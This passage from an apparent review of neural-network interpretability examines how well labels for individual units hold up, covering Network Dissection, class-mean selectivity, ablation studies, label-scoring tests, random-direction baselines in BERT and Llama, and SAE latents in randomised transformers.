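These results cover only units for which people had already agreed on a description, 194 of the 256 in the last layer. A false label on one of the other 62 units would not have counted against the method. The raters also saw only the strongest activations, which can't show that a unit is selective.

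The 194 units also suggest that the method leaves many meaningful units unlabelled. Late in training, only about 100 units in this layer passed the cutoff. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a unit may go unlabelled because it responds to something that Broden doesn't include, such as the corner of a room, or to something too specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, which would overlap poorly with "chair".

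### Later versions and tests by removal

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced the human annotators with a segmentation model that outlines objects and parts automatically and recognises 1,825 concepts. They also enlarged the masks from the top 0.5 percent of activations to the top 1 percent. They still gave each unit only its best label and kept the 0.04 cutoff for reporting a match. With masks twice as large, an unrelated concept can average almost 0.01, so the cutoff is now only about four times the chance level. Concepts that cover up to 25 percent of the pixels can now reach the cutoff.

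The update also tested one airplane unit on new images. Its IoU was 0.09, but a threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplanes above the threshold and the share of other images below it.

The unit carries information about airplanes, but only two of the dataset's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the unit made errors at the same rate on images with and without airplanes, and every class had equally many images, only about one in 85 of the images above the threshold would show an airplane. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) also found that units Network Dissection described as object detectors had poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates.

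A different test is to remove units and measure how much worse the network performs. For each kind of scene, the 2020 study ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 by how much accuracy fell when each was set to zero. The four most important units for ski resorts had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network could distinguish ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 percent accuracy, which fell to 64.0 percent when those four units were removed and to 53.5 percent, close to chance (50 percent), when the top 20 were removed. When the top 20 were kept and the other 492 removed, accuracy was 77.7 percent.

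Recognition of each kind of scene therefore depends heavily on a few units. However, the study chose these units by their effect on recognition, so the result doesn't confirm their labels. Removing the "snow" unit could harm recognition of ski resorts even if the unit also responded to clouds. The units that matched concepts best also tended to be important for many kinds of scene, so a good label doesn't imply a narrow role.

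Bau and colleagues tested the labels more directly in a network that generates pictures of churches. They removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees, which cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3 percent over 10,000 pictures but left buildings and other objects the same. This supports both the label and the selectivity of the group, though almost half of the tree pixels remained and the result gives little evidence about any single unit. It also weakens Freiesleben's argument that removing units with a shared label would probably make little difference, although that argument was about classifiers.

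Other researchers have since changed the units and the labels. CLIP-Dissect replaced outlined concepts with a large vocabulary, and later methods allow logical formulas as labels. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, look for concepts in groups of directions instead of single units. They insert a rotation and its reverse into the network, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and choose the rotation so that each group captures a different part of the evidence for a prediction. Bau and colleagues had used a random rotation to show that single units are unusually good places to look for concepts, but their result did not show that single units are the best places to look.

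## AlexNet's butterfly unit and the choice of selectivity score

If a unit is a detector for some kind of object, we should be able to use it to detect that object. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, using AlexNet and ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, so that the network's mistakes would not count against its units. They then recorded 233 channels in the last convolutional layer (conv5) and 2,738 and 2,239 neurons in the two layers above it (fc6 and fc7), and scored the same units in several ways.

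### Several scores for the same units

Four of the scores matter most here:

- Precision on top images is the share of the 60 most activating photographs that belong to the most common class among them. Zhou and colleagues had used a similar measure in 2015, with human raters, and called a unit an object detector if it scored above 0.75.
- Class-mean selectivity compares a unit's average activation on its favourite class with its average on everything else.
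- Recall at perfect precision is the share of a class's photographs that activate the unit more than any photograph from another class does.
- Maximum informedness is the highest value of recall + specificity − 1 over all classes and thresholds, where specificity is the share of other photographs that stay below the threshold.

The selectivity scores gave very different results. In fc7, 14 units had a precision above 0.9, while 1,487 had a class-mean selectivity above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision that Gale and colleagues found was only 0.08, for an fc7 unit whose top photographs were nearly all monarch butterflies (precision 0.97). At least one photograph of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92 percent of the monarch photographs did.

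Recall at perfect precision is a harsh measure, since one photograph from outside the class can greatly lower a unit's score. But the pattern was similar when Gale and colleagues allowed 5 percent errors, and some networks do have units that meet the strict standard. Bowers and colleagues had earlier found such units in small recurrent networks trained to recall lists of words. These units were more active for every word containing a certain letter than for any word without it.

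### Why class-mean selectivity runs high

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted the class-mean index from neuroscience. If μ₁ is a unit's average activation on the class with the highest average, and μ₂ is its average on all the other classes, then

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

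The trouble is that μ₂ averages over 999 classes, so strong responses to a few of them barely change it. Suppose a unit is equally active on k of C equally common classes and silent on the rest. The index is then

(C − k) / (C + k − 2)

With 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to ten of them scores 0.98, and one that responds equally to fifty still scores 0.91. With ten classes, a unit that responds equally to two scores only 0.80. A score of 0.9 is therefore much easier to reach on ImageNet than on a small dataset.

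AlexNet's units show the same weakness. In fc7 the index averaged 0.848 for each unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best. One neuron scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", so its average activation was nearly ten times as high on maypoles as on other photographs, and more than nine times as high on chainsaws. The most common class among its top photographs was "orangutan", at 14 percent. Anyone who reports only the class with the highest index is using a label budget of one, which would leave out this neuron's response to chainsaws.

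The index also tends to be higher for units that are rarely active. Gale and colleagues give a constructed example in which a unit is active on a single image and scores 1, the maximum. Noise alone can also produce a high score. If a unit is equally active on a random one in 1,000 of the photographs, an average class will have 0.7 active photographs, but the class with the most, out of 1,000 classes, will typically have about five, which gives an index of about 0.75. If the unit is active on one photograph in 100, noise gives about 0.4, and at one in six only about 0.1. An index of 0.75 is therefore good evidence of selectivity only if the unit is active too often for noise to explain the score.

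Synthetic images that strongly activate a unit do not settle what it is selective for either. Gale and colleagues generated such images for each unit and asked volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 percent of the volunteers said yes for fewer than 5 percent of the units in conv5 and fc6. The volunteers saw dogs in the images for one of these units, a conv5 channel. The photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but its class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

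### A butterfly detector that misses butterflies

Neuron 1199 in fc6 clearly responds more strongly to monarch butterflies than to other classes. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 are monarchs, so its precision is 0.98. A neuron that produced noise would typically have at most two photographs of any one class in its top 60, a precision of 0.03. Neuron 1199 is active on about a sixth of the photographs, and its class-mean selectivity is 0.92. Noise active at that rate would score about 0.1.

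But the data contain 1,241 monarchs, and a threshold that includes only the top 60 photographs misses 95 percent of them. The missed monarchs are spread over the neuron's whole range. Their average activation is 39, compared with a maximum of 95, and 72 of them do not activate the neuron at all.

A lower threshold includes more monarchs but also more of the other photographs. Gale and colleagues report that at the threshold where informedness peaks at 0.82, more than 99 percent of the photographs above the threshold are not monarchs. Their other figures imply slightly less, though the difference is too small to affect the argument. The neuron's activation is zero for 72 monarchs, so recall can be at most 94 percent. With an informedness of 0.82, at most 12 percent of the other photographs can then be above the threshold. That is about 88,000 photographs, or 98.7 percent of everything above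 the threshold.

As with the airplane unit in the later version of Network Dissection, the cause is rarity: only one photograph in 581 shows a monarch. Suppose the threshold catches 90 percent of monarchs and 8 percent of other photographs, which gives an informedness of 0.82:

| Photographs tested | Monarchs above threshold | Others above threshold | Monarchs as a share of those above |
|---|---|---|---|
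| 1,241 monarchs and 1,241 others | 1,117 | 99 | 92% |
| All 721,536 | 1,117 | 57,624 | 2% |

Both rows use the same neuron and threshold and differ only in the base rate, the share of photographs that show a monarch. Informedness doesn't depend on the base rate, so a detector can score 0.82 and still be wrong nearly every time it fires.

Gale and colleagues call the 99 percent a "false alarm rate", which can mislead. Their reported figures are the shares of photographs above the threshold that are not monarchs. A false-alarm rate normally means the share of non-monarchs that exceed the threshold, which is how their own methods section defines it, and by that definition the neuron's rate is at most 12 percent. A reader who misses the difference could conclude that the neuron responds to almost everything, when it does not respond to more than four fifths of the photographs.

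IoU combines both kinds of error. With the threshold at the top 60, it is 59 / (60 + 1,241 − 59), or 0.048. The neuron would only just pass Network Dissection's cutoff of 0.04, although that cutoff applies to pixels rather than whole photographs. An intermediate threshold might give a higher IoU.

The top of the range is still useful for finding a few examples of monarchs, but a detector that relied on it would miss 19 out of 20. *SuperActivators* (Goldberg, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that only the tail of the activation distribution contains reliable concept signals, and neuron 1199's top 60 photographs fit that view.

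### Forty-nine bus detectors

AlexNet was already old in 2020, so Gale and colleagues also examined units in two later classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They took 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" and tested them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed a school bus, a trolleybus or a minibus.

Each of the 49 units was, on average, more active on photographs of buses than on other photographs. None came near the 0.75 standard for an object detector. The best unit had 58 bus photographs in its top 100, and nine units had none. One of those nine had the highest IoU for "bus" of any unit in the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, at 0.11. It was active to some degree on 99 percent of the bus photographs and 82 percent of the others.

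The comparison is a little unfair to Network Dissection. Each ImageNet photograph has only one class label, so a response to a bus in the background of a street scene counts as an error here, whereas under Network Dissection it would count as correct if the unit marked the right pixels. Buses also make up only 0.3 percent of the photographs, so one VGG-16 unit with 45 buses in its top 100 had 150 times as many as expected by chance. But background buses can hardly explain why nine units had no labelled bus among their strongest responses. A reader would normally take the label "bus" to mean much more than that these units are more active on buses than on most things.

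### Selective for a pattern?

One could reply that ImageNet's classes are the wrong concepts. Neuron 1199 might respond to a pattern of orange and black patches, for example. It would then respond strongly to monarchs with open wings but not to monarchs whose wings are closed or half out of the frame, and some of its "errors" would be correct responses to the same pattern in images of other things. Gale and colleagues accept part of this reply, since they think the neuron responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes.

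The neuron may well detect a visual pattern rather than monarch butterflies, but then "monarch butterfly" is the wrong label. Testing this would require defining the pattern, marking it in photographs chosen without looking at the neuron's activations, and measuring how often the neuron misses the pattern and how often it fires without it. If the pattern is defined only as whatever activates the neuron, every neuron counts as perfectly selective.

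The dispute is partly about what counts as an object detector. Gale and colleagues suggest that a unit might reasonably count as one if some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Neither of the two thresholds above meets both conditions for neuron 1199. At the top 60, it has 59 hits and 1,182 misses, and at the lower threshold, false alarms outnumber hits by dozens to one.

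### Do networks need selective units?

Even a perfectly measured preference might not affect the network's performance. Morcos and colleagues tested this by removing individual units (ablation). In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's class-mean selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. The results were similar when they replaced class-mean selectivity with mutual information, which can also be high for a unit that distinguishes several classes.

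Ablation has an important weakness. If several units carry the same information, removing one of them does little harm even when the information is essential. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided the problem by changing how much selectivity a network learns in the first place. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

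A positive α encourages selective units and a negative α discourages them. Discouraging them raised accuracy by more than 2 percent in one network. In another, selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with an accuracy loss of only about 2 percent. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested. Selectivity mostly fell in combinations of units too, so the suppressed selectivity had not simply moved there.

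This is strong evidence that image classifiers can manage without class-selective units, but it doesn't show that the selective units in an ordinary network do nothing. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which removing class-selective units harmed recognition of particular classes, while gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged. This would help reconcile Morcos and colleagues' results with the ski-resort experiment, where removing a few units badly damaged recognition of one kind of scene. Both studies by Morcos concern selectivity for whole classes, and in the earlier one, Morcos and colleagues state that they did not examine selectivity for simpler features.

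When researchers label units, selectivity and importance need separate tests, because a unit can be an excellent detector of something the network hardly uses. A network can also recognise monarchs very well without a monarch unit, by combining many individually unreliable units.

### Two tests for a score

Gale and colleagues showed that different scores give conflicting results, but they did not show which to trust. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores themselves to find out. They reasoned that making a correct label much too narrow or much too broad should lower its score.

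1. Start with a unit and its correct or best label, and mark which inputs the label applies to.
2. For the missing-labels test, delete each mark with a probability of one half. The label now covers about half of what it should, like "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
3. For the extra-labels test, already described, double the marks at random instead. The label is now too broad, like "animal" for a dog unit.
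4. Recalculate the score, on a scale where the best possible value is 1 and the worst is 0, and count the unit as a success if the score has fallen by more than 0.001.
5. Pass the score only if it succeeds for more than 90 percent of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated ones that match their labels perfectly.

The real units came from image and language models and included output neurons, hidden neurons and directions trained to recognise a concept. Of 18 scoring methods, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Two pairs of these scores are closely related. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank labels in the same order, and correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each list's average from its values.

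A small calculation shows why the other scores fail. Suppose a unit is active on exactly ten of 10,000 images and its correct label applies to exactly those ten, so every score in the table starts at 1. The middle columns give the score after deleting five marks or adding ten, and the last two give the share of real units whose score fell in Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments.

| Score | Half the marks deleted | Marks doubled | Real units: deleted | Real units: doubled |
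|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 | 46% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 94% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 94% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 99.9% |
| AUC, ranking images by activation | 0.9998 | 0.75 | 53% | 99.99% |
| AUC, ranking images by label | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 95% | 59% |
| Informedness | 0.9995 | 0.50 | not tested | not tested |
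| Class-mean selectivity | 0.999 | 1.00 | not tested | not tested |

Precision fails the extra-labels test because it is computed only from the top group of images, so a label as broad as "thing" would get a perfect score.

AUC has two versions, and each fails a different test. The usual version, which INVERT maximises, ranks images by activation. When half the labels are missing, the five unlabelled images that activate the unit are far outnumbered by the 9,990 that don't, so the score hardly changes. The other version swaps the roles of activation and label, and measures whether active images are more likely to have the label. It fails to detect extra labels for the same reason, and the low figure of 59 percent for the extra-labels test is for this version.

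The cause in both cases is the rarity of the concept. With perfectly matching units, both versions of AUC pass when a concept appears in at least 1 percent of inputs and fail when it appears in 0.1 percent, which is about how often a single class appears in ImageNet. Class-mean selectivity was not among the 18 methods, but by this calculation it barely responds to either change, so a unit that doesn't respond to half of a class can still score a perfect 1.

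The missing-labels test is directly relevant to label budgets. Suppose a unit is active on ten photographs of harps and ten of tractors, out of 10,000, and a method with a budget of one labels it "harp", leaving "tractor" as a missing label. The usual AUC for "harp" is 0.9995, so the unit looks almost perfectly selective for harps. Its IoU is only 0.5, which shows that the label leaves out much of what the unit responds to. A single label is much less misleading when it is reported with a score that drops when the label is incomplete.

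The choice of inputs matters as much as the formula. Bills and colleagues scored their explanations of GPT-2 neurons with correlation, which passes the extra-labels test, but they calculated it on a mixture of top inputs and random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues ran the test on a similar mixture, with 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent and 25 chosen at random, correlation fell for only 60 percent of units. Oversampling the top inputs makes any score behave more like precision.

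Passing the tests is a minimum requirement and doesn't prove that a score is good. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore tried the scores on units whose function they already knew, such as output neurons, to see whether correct labels outranked incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is near 0, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU and F1 each 0.81, the second version of AUC 0.77 and precision 0.67. This ranking supports the tests, although recall scored 0.80, almost the same as IoU, despite failing the missing-labels test. The paper also acknowledges that hidden neurons may behave differently from output neurons.

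### Asking people about more than the top images

Researchers have kept using top images partly because doing so is cheap. Calculating a correlation requires knowing whether each image contains the concept, and paying people to check 50,000 images for one unit and one label costs about $600. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a way to do it for $2.16.

Most of the saving comes from choosing which images to show. SigLIP, an image-and-text model, first predicts where the concept appears. The method then draws four fifths of its sample in proportion to how much each image is likely to contribute to the correlation, and the remaining fifth uniformly. An image five times as likely to be chosen counts for a fifth as much in the result, so the estimate is not biased towards the top images. For the same accuracy, this needs about a thirteenth as many images as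 uniform sampling.

The rest comes from handling mistakes by the raters, who were wrong about 23 percent of the time. These mistakes recreate the butterfly problem when a concept is rare. If a concept appears in ten of 10,000 images, raters with that error rate would correctly mark about eight of them and wrongly mark about 2,300 others. The method therefore uses Bayes' rule to combine several ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5 percent, three yes votes out of three give a probability of 66 percent and two out of three give 15 percent, whereas a majority vote would treat both as a definite yes.

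*Beyond Top Activations* applied this to 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Five labelling methods each gave every neuron one label, and three people rated each of 180 images per label. The best method's labels had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activations. A label with a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in a neuron's activations.

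That method, Linear Explanations, was the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations. MAIA and DnD, which are more elaborate and use large language models, did no better than simpler methods. The study attributes this partly to descriptions that fit the top images too narrowly. The first version of *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) suggests that MAIA and DnD might do better on sparse-autoencoder latents, whose top inputs may be more representative.

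The low average is partly due to the scoring method, because a yes-or-no label cannot predict how strongly a neuron responds to different images of the same thing, and rater errors can distort the scores. The study compares labelling methods with one another and not with random directions, so it doesn't show how far the neurons exceed a null baseline. Individual neurons also varied widely. One in the ResNet responded to both trains and invertebrates, which no single simple label could cover. Several in the vision transformer had correlations above 0.5, including one that seemed to be active only on ibex and mountain goats.

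## Random directions in BERT and in a clinical language-model study

The people who rated labels for image classifiers saw only real units, so their answers can't show how well a random direction would have done. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Tolga Bolukbasi, Adam Pearce and colleagues at Google compared neurons with random directions in a language model. They looked for neurons with a clear meaning and found many, but random directions looked just as meaningful.

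### One neuron, three themes

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every sentence, and its final layer represents that marker with 768 numbers, which researchers often use as a summary of the whole sentence. The study treats each of these numbers as a neuron. To find out what a neuron responds to, the researchers read the ten sentences in a corpus that activated it most.

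On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 are questions about what a particular song means. In the Wikipedia passages, they begin with a date and describe an event, such as talks about a new football stadium. In the novels, characters take things out of pockets and briefcases. A reader who saw only one of these corpora would probably have labelled the neuron with some confidence. The neurons in the study averaged 2.5 distinct themes across the four corpora.

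### Neurons, random directions and random sentences

The researchers then judged sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained a neuron's top sentences, some contained a random direction's, and some were drawn at random from a corpus. Two annotators looked at each set and noted any pattern shared by at least three sentences. They knew which corpus the sentences came from but not how they had been chosen.

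| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 2 | 3 | 6.8 |
| Top of a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 6 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Random choice | 4 of 29 (14%) | 11 | 14 | 5.1 |

The annotators agreed on patterns in random sets of sentences less often than in top sets, which shows that they were not simply imagining the themes. Requiring two people to agree helped a lot, because individual annotators saw a pattern in about a third of their judgments of random sets.

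Random directions, which training never singled out, have themes as often as neurons do, and their themes cover as many sentences. A clear theme is therefore no evidence that a neuron is special. If ten sentences for a neuron are all about songs, we can't conclude that the neuron detects songs. The neurons may still encode something, but we can't determine that from this test.

The samples are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the original paper gives no confidence intervals. If the sets are independent, the 95 percent intervals are roughly 61 to 91 percent for neurons, 66 to 91 percent for random directions and 5 to 31 percent for random sentences. The random sentences clearly differ from the other two, but neurons could be up to about 18 percentage points more readable than random directions, or up to about 23 points less readable.

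### Why a random direction has a theme

Sentences that BERT represents similarly tend to score similarly along any direction, as related concepts do. So when one sentence scores near the top along a random direction, some of its neighbours usually do too.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how close the top ten sentences were to one another and how close each was to its nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. If the theme comes from a local cluster, the two sets of distances should be similar. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one (p = 0.0004). The difference is in the predicted direction, but both overlaps are so low that local clusters may be only part of the explanation.

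Unusual sentences also recur in the top ten of many neurons. On Quora, the 1 percent of sentences furthest from the rest fill 48 percent of the top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric is in the top ten of 56 neurons. These outliers can't be the whole cause either, since the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10 percent of sentences.

The theme changes with the corpus because each corpus covers only a narrow part of the language and occupies its own region of BERT's representation space. A simple linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. The Quora questions that lie furthest along a direction are therefore in a different neighbourhood from the sentences from novels that lie furthest along it, and each neighbourhood has its own theme. Similarly, many of the northernmost towns in France have Flemish names and many of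 those in Japan have Ainu names, but that doesn't make "north" mean Flemish or Ainu.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The study distinguishes three ways a model might represent a concept. A global concept becomes more common further along a direction, whatever kind of text the starting point represents. A dataset-level concept does so only in the region that one corpus occupies. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept steadily increases. A theme among the top ten sentences could come from any of these.

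Bolukbasi and colleagues used the whole range of activations to look for directions that hold more widely. They divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word or symbol rose or fell steadily from group to group. A random ordering of five groups would show such a trend 1.7 percent of the time. Between 23 and 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed one within a single corpus, but only 1.9 percent did in all four corpora.

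By chance alone, steady trends in all four corpora would occur in far fewer than one in a million pairs, so some directions in BERT do have a consistent relationship to words across very different texts. Most of the trends in any one corpus are less general. Quotation marks and common words such as "can" and "is" had the most steady trends, rather than topics like songs or battles. The study gives these figures only for neurons, but a random direction is a mixture of neurons and might well give similar figures.

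*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that this advice still applies to newer methods. They examined explanations of SAE latents in two language models, scoring about 250 latents per experiment in several ways, including the correlation score that Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2 neurons. For the smaller model, the average of this correlation score ranged only from 0.57 to 0.71 across four corpora, but the scores of individual latents changed so much that stable differences between latents accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation.

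The ten best latents on one general collection of web text had almost nothing in common with the ten best on another. A latent may score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code because it is specific to one of them, but that can hardly explain a difference between two general collections. Even two random samples from the same corpus gave unrelated rankings by this score. The ten best-explained latents that a researcher displays may therefore rank highest only by chance in one sample.

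### Are language-model neurons special at all?

The BERT result seems to conflict with Network Dissection, where a random rotation removed 80 percent of the unique detectors in an image classifier, but the two studies used very different tests. Network Dissection scored units over a whole dataset and applied a cutoff, whereas the BERT annotators gave yes-or-no answers about ten sentences.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran a more sensitive test on language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They matched each unit in one model to the most correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation of the matched pairs on new sentences. They then repeated this after randomly rotating the units of one model. If neurons were arbitrary directions, the rotation would make no difference. Instead, the average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, and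 it dropped in all 12 pairs of models. Rotation also weakened the match with human brain scans, by 17 percent in one experiment and 27 percent in another.

Language-model neurons therefore have a slight advantage over random directions, which keep more than nine tenths of the agreement between models. A comparison of 25 sets of sentences with 33 others could easily miss an advantage this small. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match and found that it matched better than the original neurons, which is why they call the neurons "partially canonical".

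### Three kinds of unit in clinical text

Since 2023, SAE researchers have often used random directions as a baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compared 150 SAE latents with 150 random directions, as well as with neurons and two older statistical methods. The latents' explanations predicted their activations much better overall, but the advantage was minimal in the model's final layer.

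Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, used the same kind of baseline in a study of clinical trials. The main aim was to predict from a trial's registered plan whether the trial would finish or stop early, and to explain the prediction through named concepts. To find out whether this required an SAE, Shen tried three kinds of unit, all computed from layer 19 of an open language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

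- 65,536 latents from an SAE that had already been trained
- the layer's own 4,096 neurons
- 65,536 random directions, with negative activations set to zero

For every token, Shen kept only the 24 strongest latents, the 24 strongest random directions and the two strongest neurons, a similar share of each type. A statistical model then selected the units that best predicted how trials ended. For each selected unit, Shen gave a language model text on which the unit was most active and text on which it was inactive, and the model generated two possible names. Shen kept the name that worked better on a second set of trials and tested it on a third.

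In that test, another language model saw only the name and had to pick out which ten of 20 passages activated the unit. A name passed if the Matthews correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no lists, was at least 0.7, which allows up to three mistakes. The standard version used the ten passages that activated the unit most, and the harder version used ten that ranged from weak to strong activation.

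| Units that predict trial completion | SAE latents | Neurons | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 162 | 92 | 162 |
| Names that pass the standard test | 46% | 25% | 20% |
| Names that pass the harder test | 25% | 7% | 4% |
| Correlation of predicted and real activations | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| AUC for passages written to fit the name | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Every unit got a name, as it would with a budget of one label per unit. The names of 54 percent of the latents and 80 percent of the random directions failed the standard test. Without that test, they would have looked as good as the names that passed.

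Twenty percent of the random directions passed the test, whereas guessing would pass only about once in 800 attempts, so many of their names do describe the passages that activate them most. This matches the BERT result, except that language models replaced the annotators. Most of these directions failed when the test included weaker activations.

The comparison is biased towards the SAE, because the statistical model could select only latents whose names had already passed a similar test. Of 11,082 named latents, 1,772 (16 percent) had passed. The neurons and random directions were not screened this way, so we can't tell how much of the SAE's lead in the table comes from the screening. Even among the screened latents, fewer than half passed the new test.

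A separate experiment avoids this problem. Shen took 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy, that experts had marked in the entry requirements of 1,000 trials. For each attribute, Shen chose the best unit of each kind on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. SAE latents detected 58 attributes with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 19 for random directions and 5 for neurons. The neurons were at a disadvantage because there were far fewer of them to search, but the SAE and the random dictionary were the same size. This is the study's best evidence that training the SAE produced units that fit human concepts better.

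### Passages written for another unit's name

Shen also tried a simpler check of each unit's name. A language model wrote five passages to fit the name, and the unit's score was the share of those passages on which its activation exceeded half of its maximum on the example passages. If the name "pregnancy" fits a unit, the unit should be active on new passages about pregnancy. Shen found that these scores did not separate the three kinds of unit.

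Shen also scored units on passages written for a different unit's name. Neurons and random directions still exceeded the threshold on 36 to 66 percent of these passages, compared with 2 to 4 percent for SAE latents. A random direction could therefore do well on its own passages simply because it was active on so much text.

The second measurement can distinguish units that the plain test rates equally. For example, two hypothetical units labeled "pregnancy" might both respond to 60 percent of new passages about pregnancy, while one also responds to 55 percent of passages about other things and the other to only 3 percent. The first unit's activity gives almost no evidence about whether a passage concerns pregnancy.

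A unit's low activity on other units' passages does not by itself show that the unit is selective, since a latent that was never active would score zero. Selectivity is better judged by the difference between a unit's rate on its own passages and its rate on other units' passages. Shen does not report the rate on a unit's own passages, so we can't calculate that difference for the three kinds of unit.

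The AUC in the table does compare a unit's own passages with those written for the other names, and the SAE scores only modestly higher than random directions (0.76 against 0.71). The two results are compatible because AUC depends only on the order of the activations. A random direction can be somewhat more active on its own passages than on others and still exceed the threshold on half of the others. A monitor with a fixed threshold would raise a false alarm on each of those passages.

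Mismatched labels can also expose a fault in the test. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined a common test in which a language model reads an explanation of an SAE latent and decides whether the marked tokens in a text fit it. In the stored GPT-2 data, texts on which the latent was inactive had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, compared with 1.9 for texts on which it was active. A rule based on how many marks the inactive texts carried, without access to the explanation, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanation.

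This doesn't prove that the language models used the marks. When Chen removed the clue, the rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the accuracy of the one original scorer that Chen could rerun barely changed. The original accuracy was still poor evidence about the explanations, because a method that ignored them could score higher.

Chen then made a fairer set of texts for 49 latents and had a commercial model called Jev predict their activations from the explanations. The predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 on average. When Chen shuffled the explanations so that each latent had one written for a different latent, the correlation fell to 0.013.

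## Transformers with random weights

The random directions in BERT and Llama came from trained models, so their themes could still reflect what those models had learned. Replacing a model's weights with random numbers rules that out. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. By the usual automatic scores, SAE latents from the randomized models were about as easy to explain as latents from trained ones.

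### Five versions of each model

A transformer starts by looking up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token. Each layer then adds to this list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia, a family of open language models, in five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

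- the trained model
- a fully randomised model, in which Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance replaces each matrix of weights, including the embeddings
- a model randomised in the same way that keeps its trained embeddings
- the model at step 0, with the random weights it had before training began
- a control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding every time a token appears

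In the fully randomised model, the embedding of "vegetables" is meaningless but stays the same wherever the word appears. In the control, it is different each time, so the activations carry no consistent information about the text. No explanation should fit the control's latents, so the control tests whether the scoring method can give a bad score.

Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and at most 32 of them could be active on any token. Heap and colleagues trained the SAEs on 100 million tokens of text, at every layer of the smallest models and every fourth layer of the largest. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE.

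### How fuzzing and detection work

Every latent got one explanation and a score for it. The main score comes from a test called fuzzing:

1. Collect the passages that activate the latent most, and have a language model write an explanation of what they share. Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.
2. Take a set of test passages and put special characters around some of the tokens. In some passages these are tokens on which the latent is active, and in the others they are tokens on which it is not.
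3. Give the language model the explanation and ask which passages have the right tokens marked.
4. Calculate an AUC for how well the answers separate correctly marked passages from incorrectly marked ones.

If the explanation is "the word vegetables", for example, the model should accept a passage with "vegetables" marked and reject one with "growing" marked.

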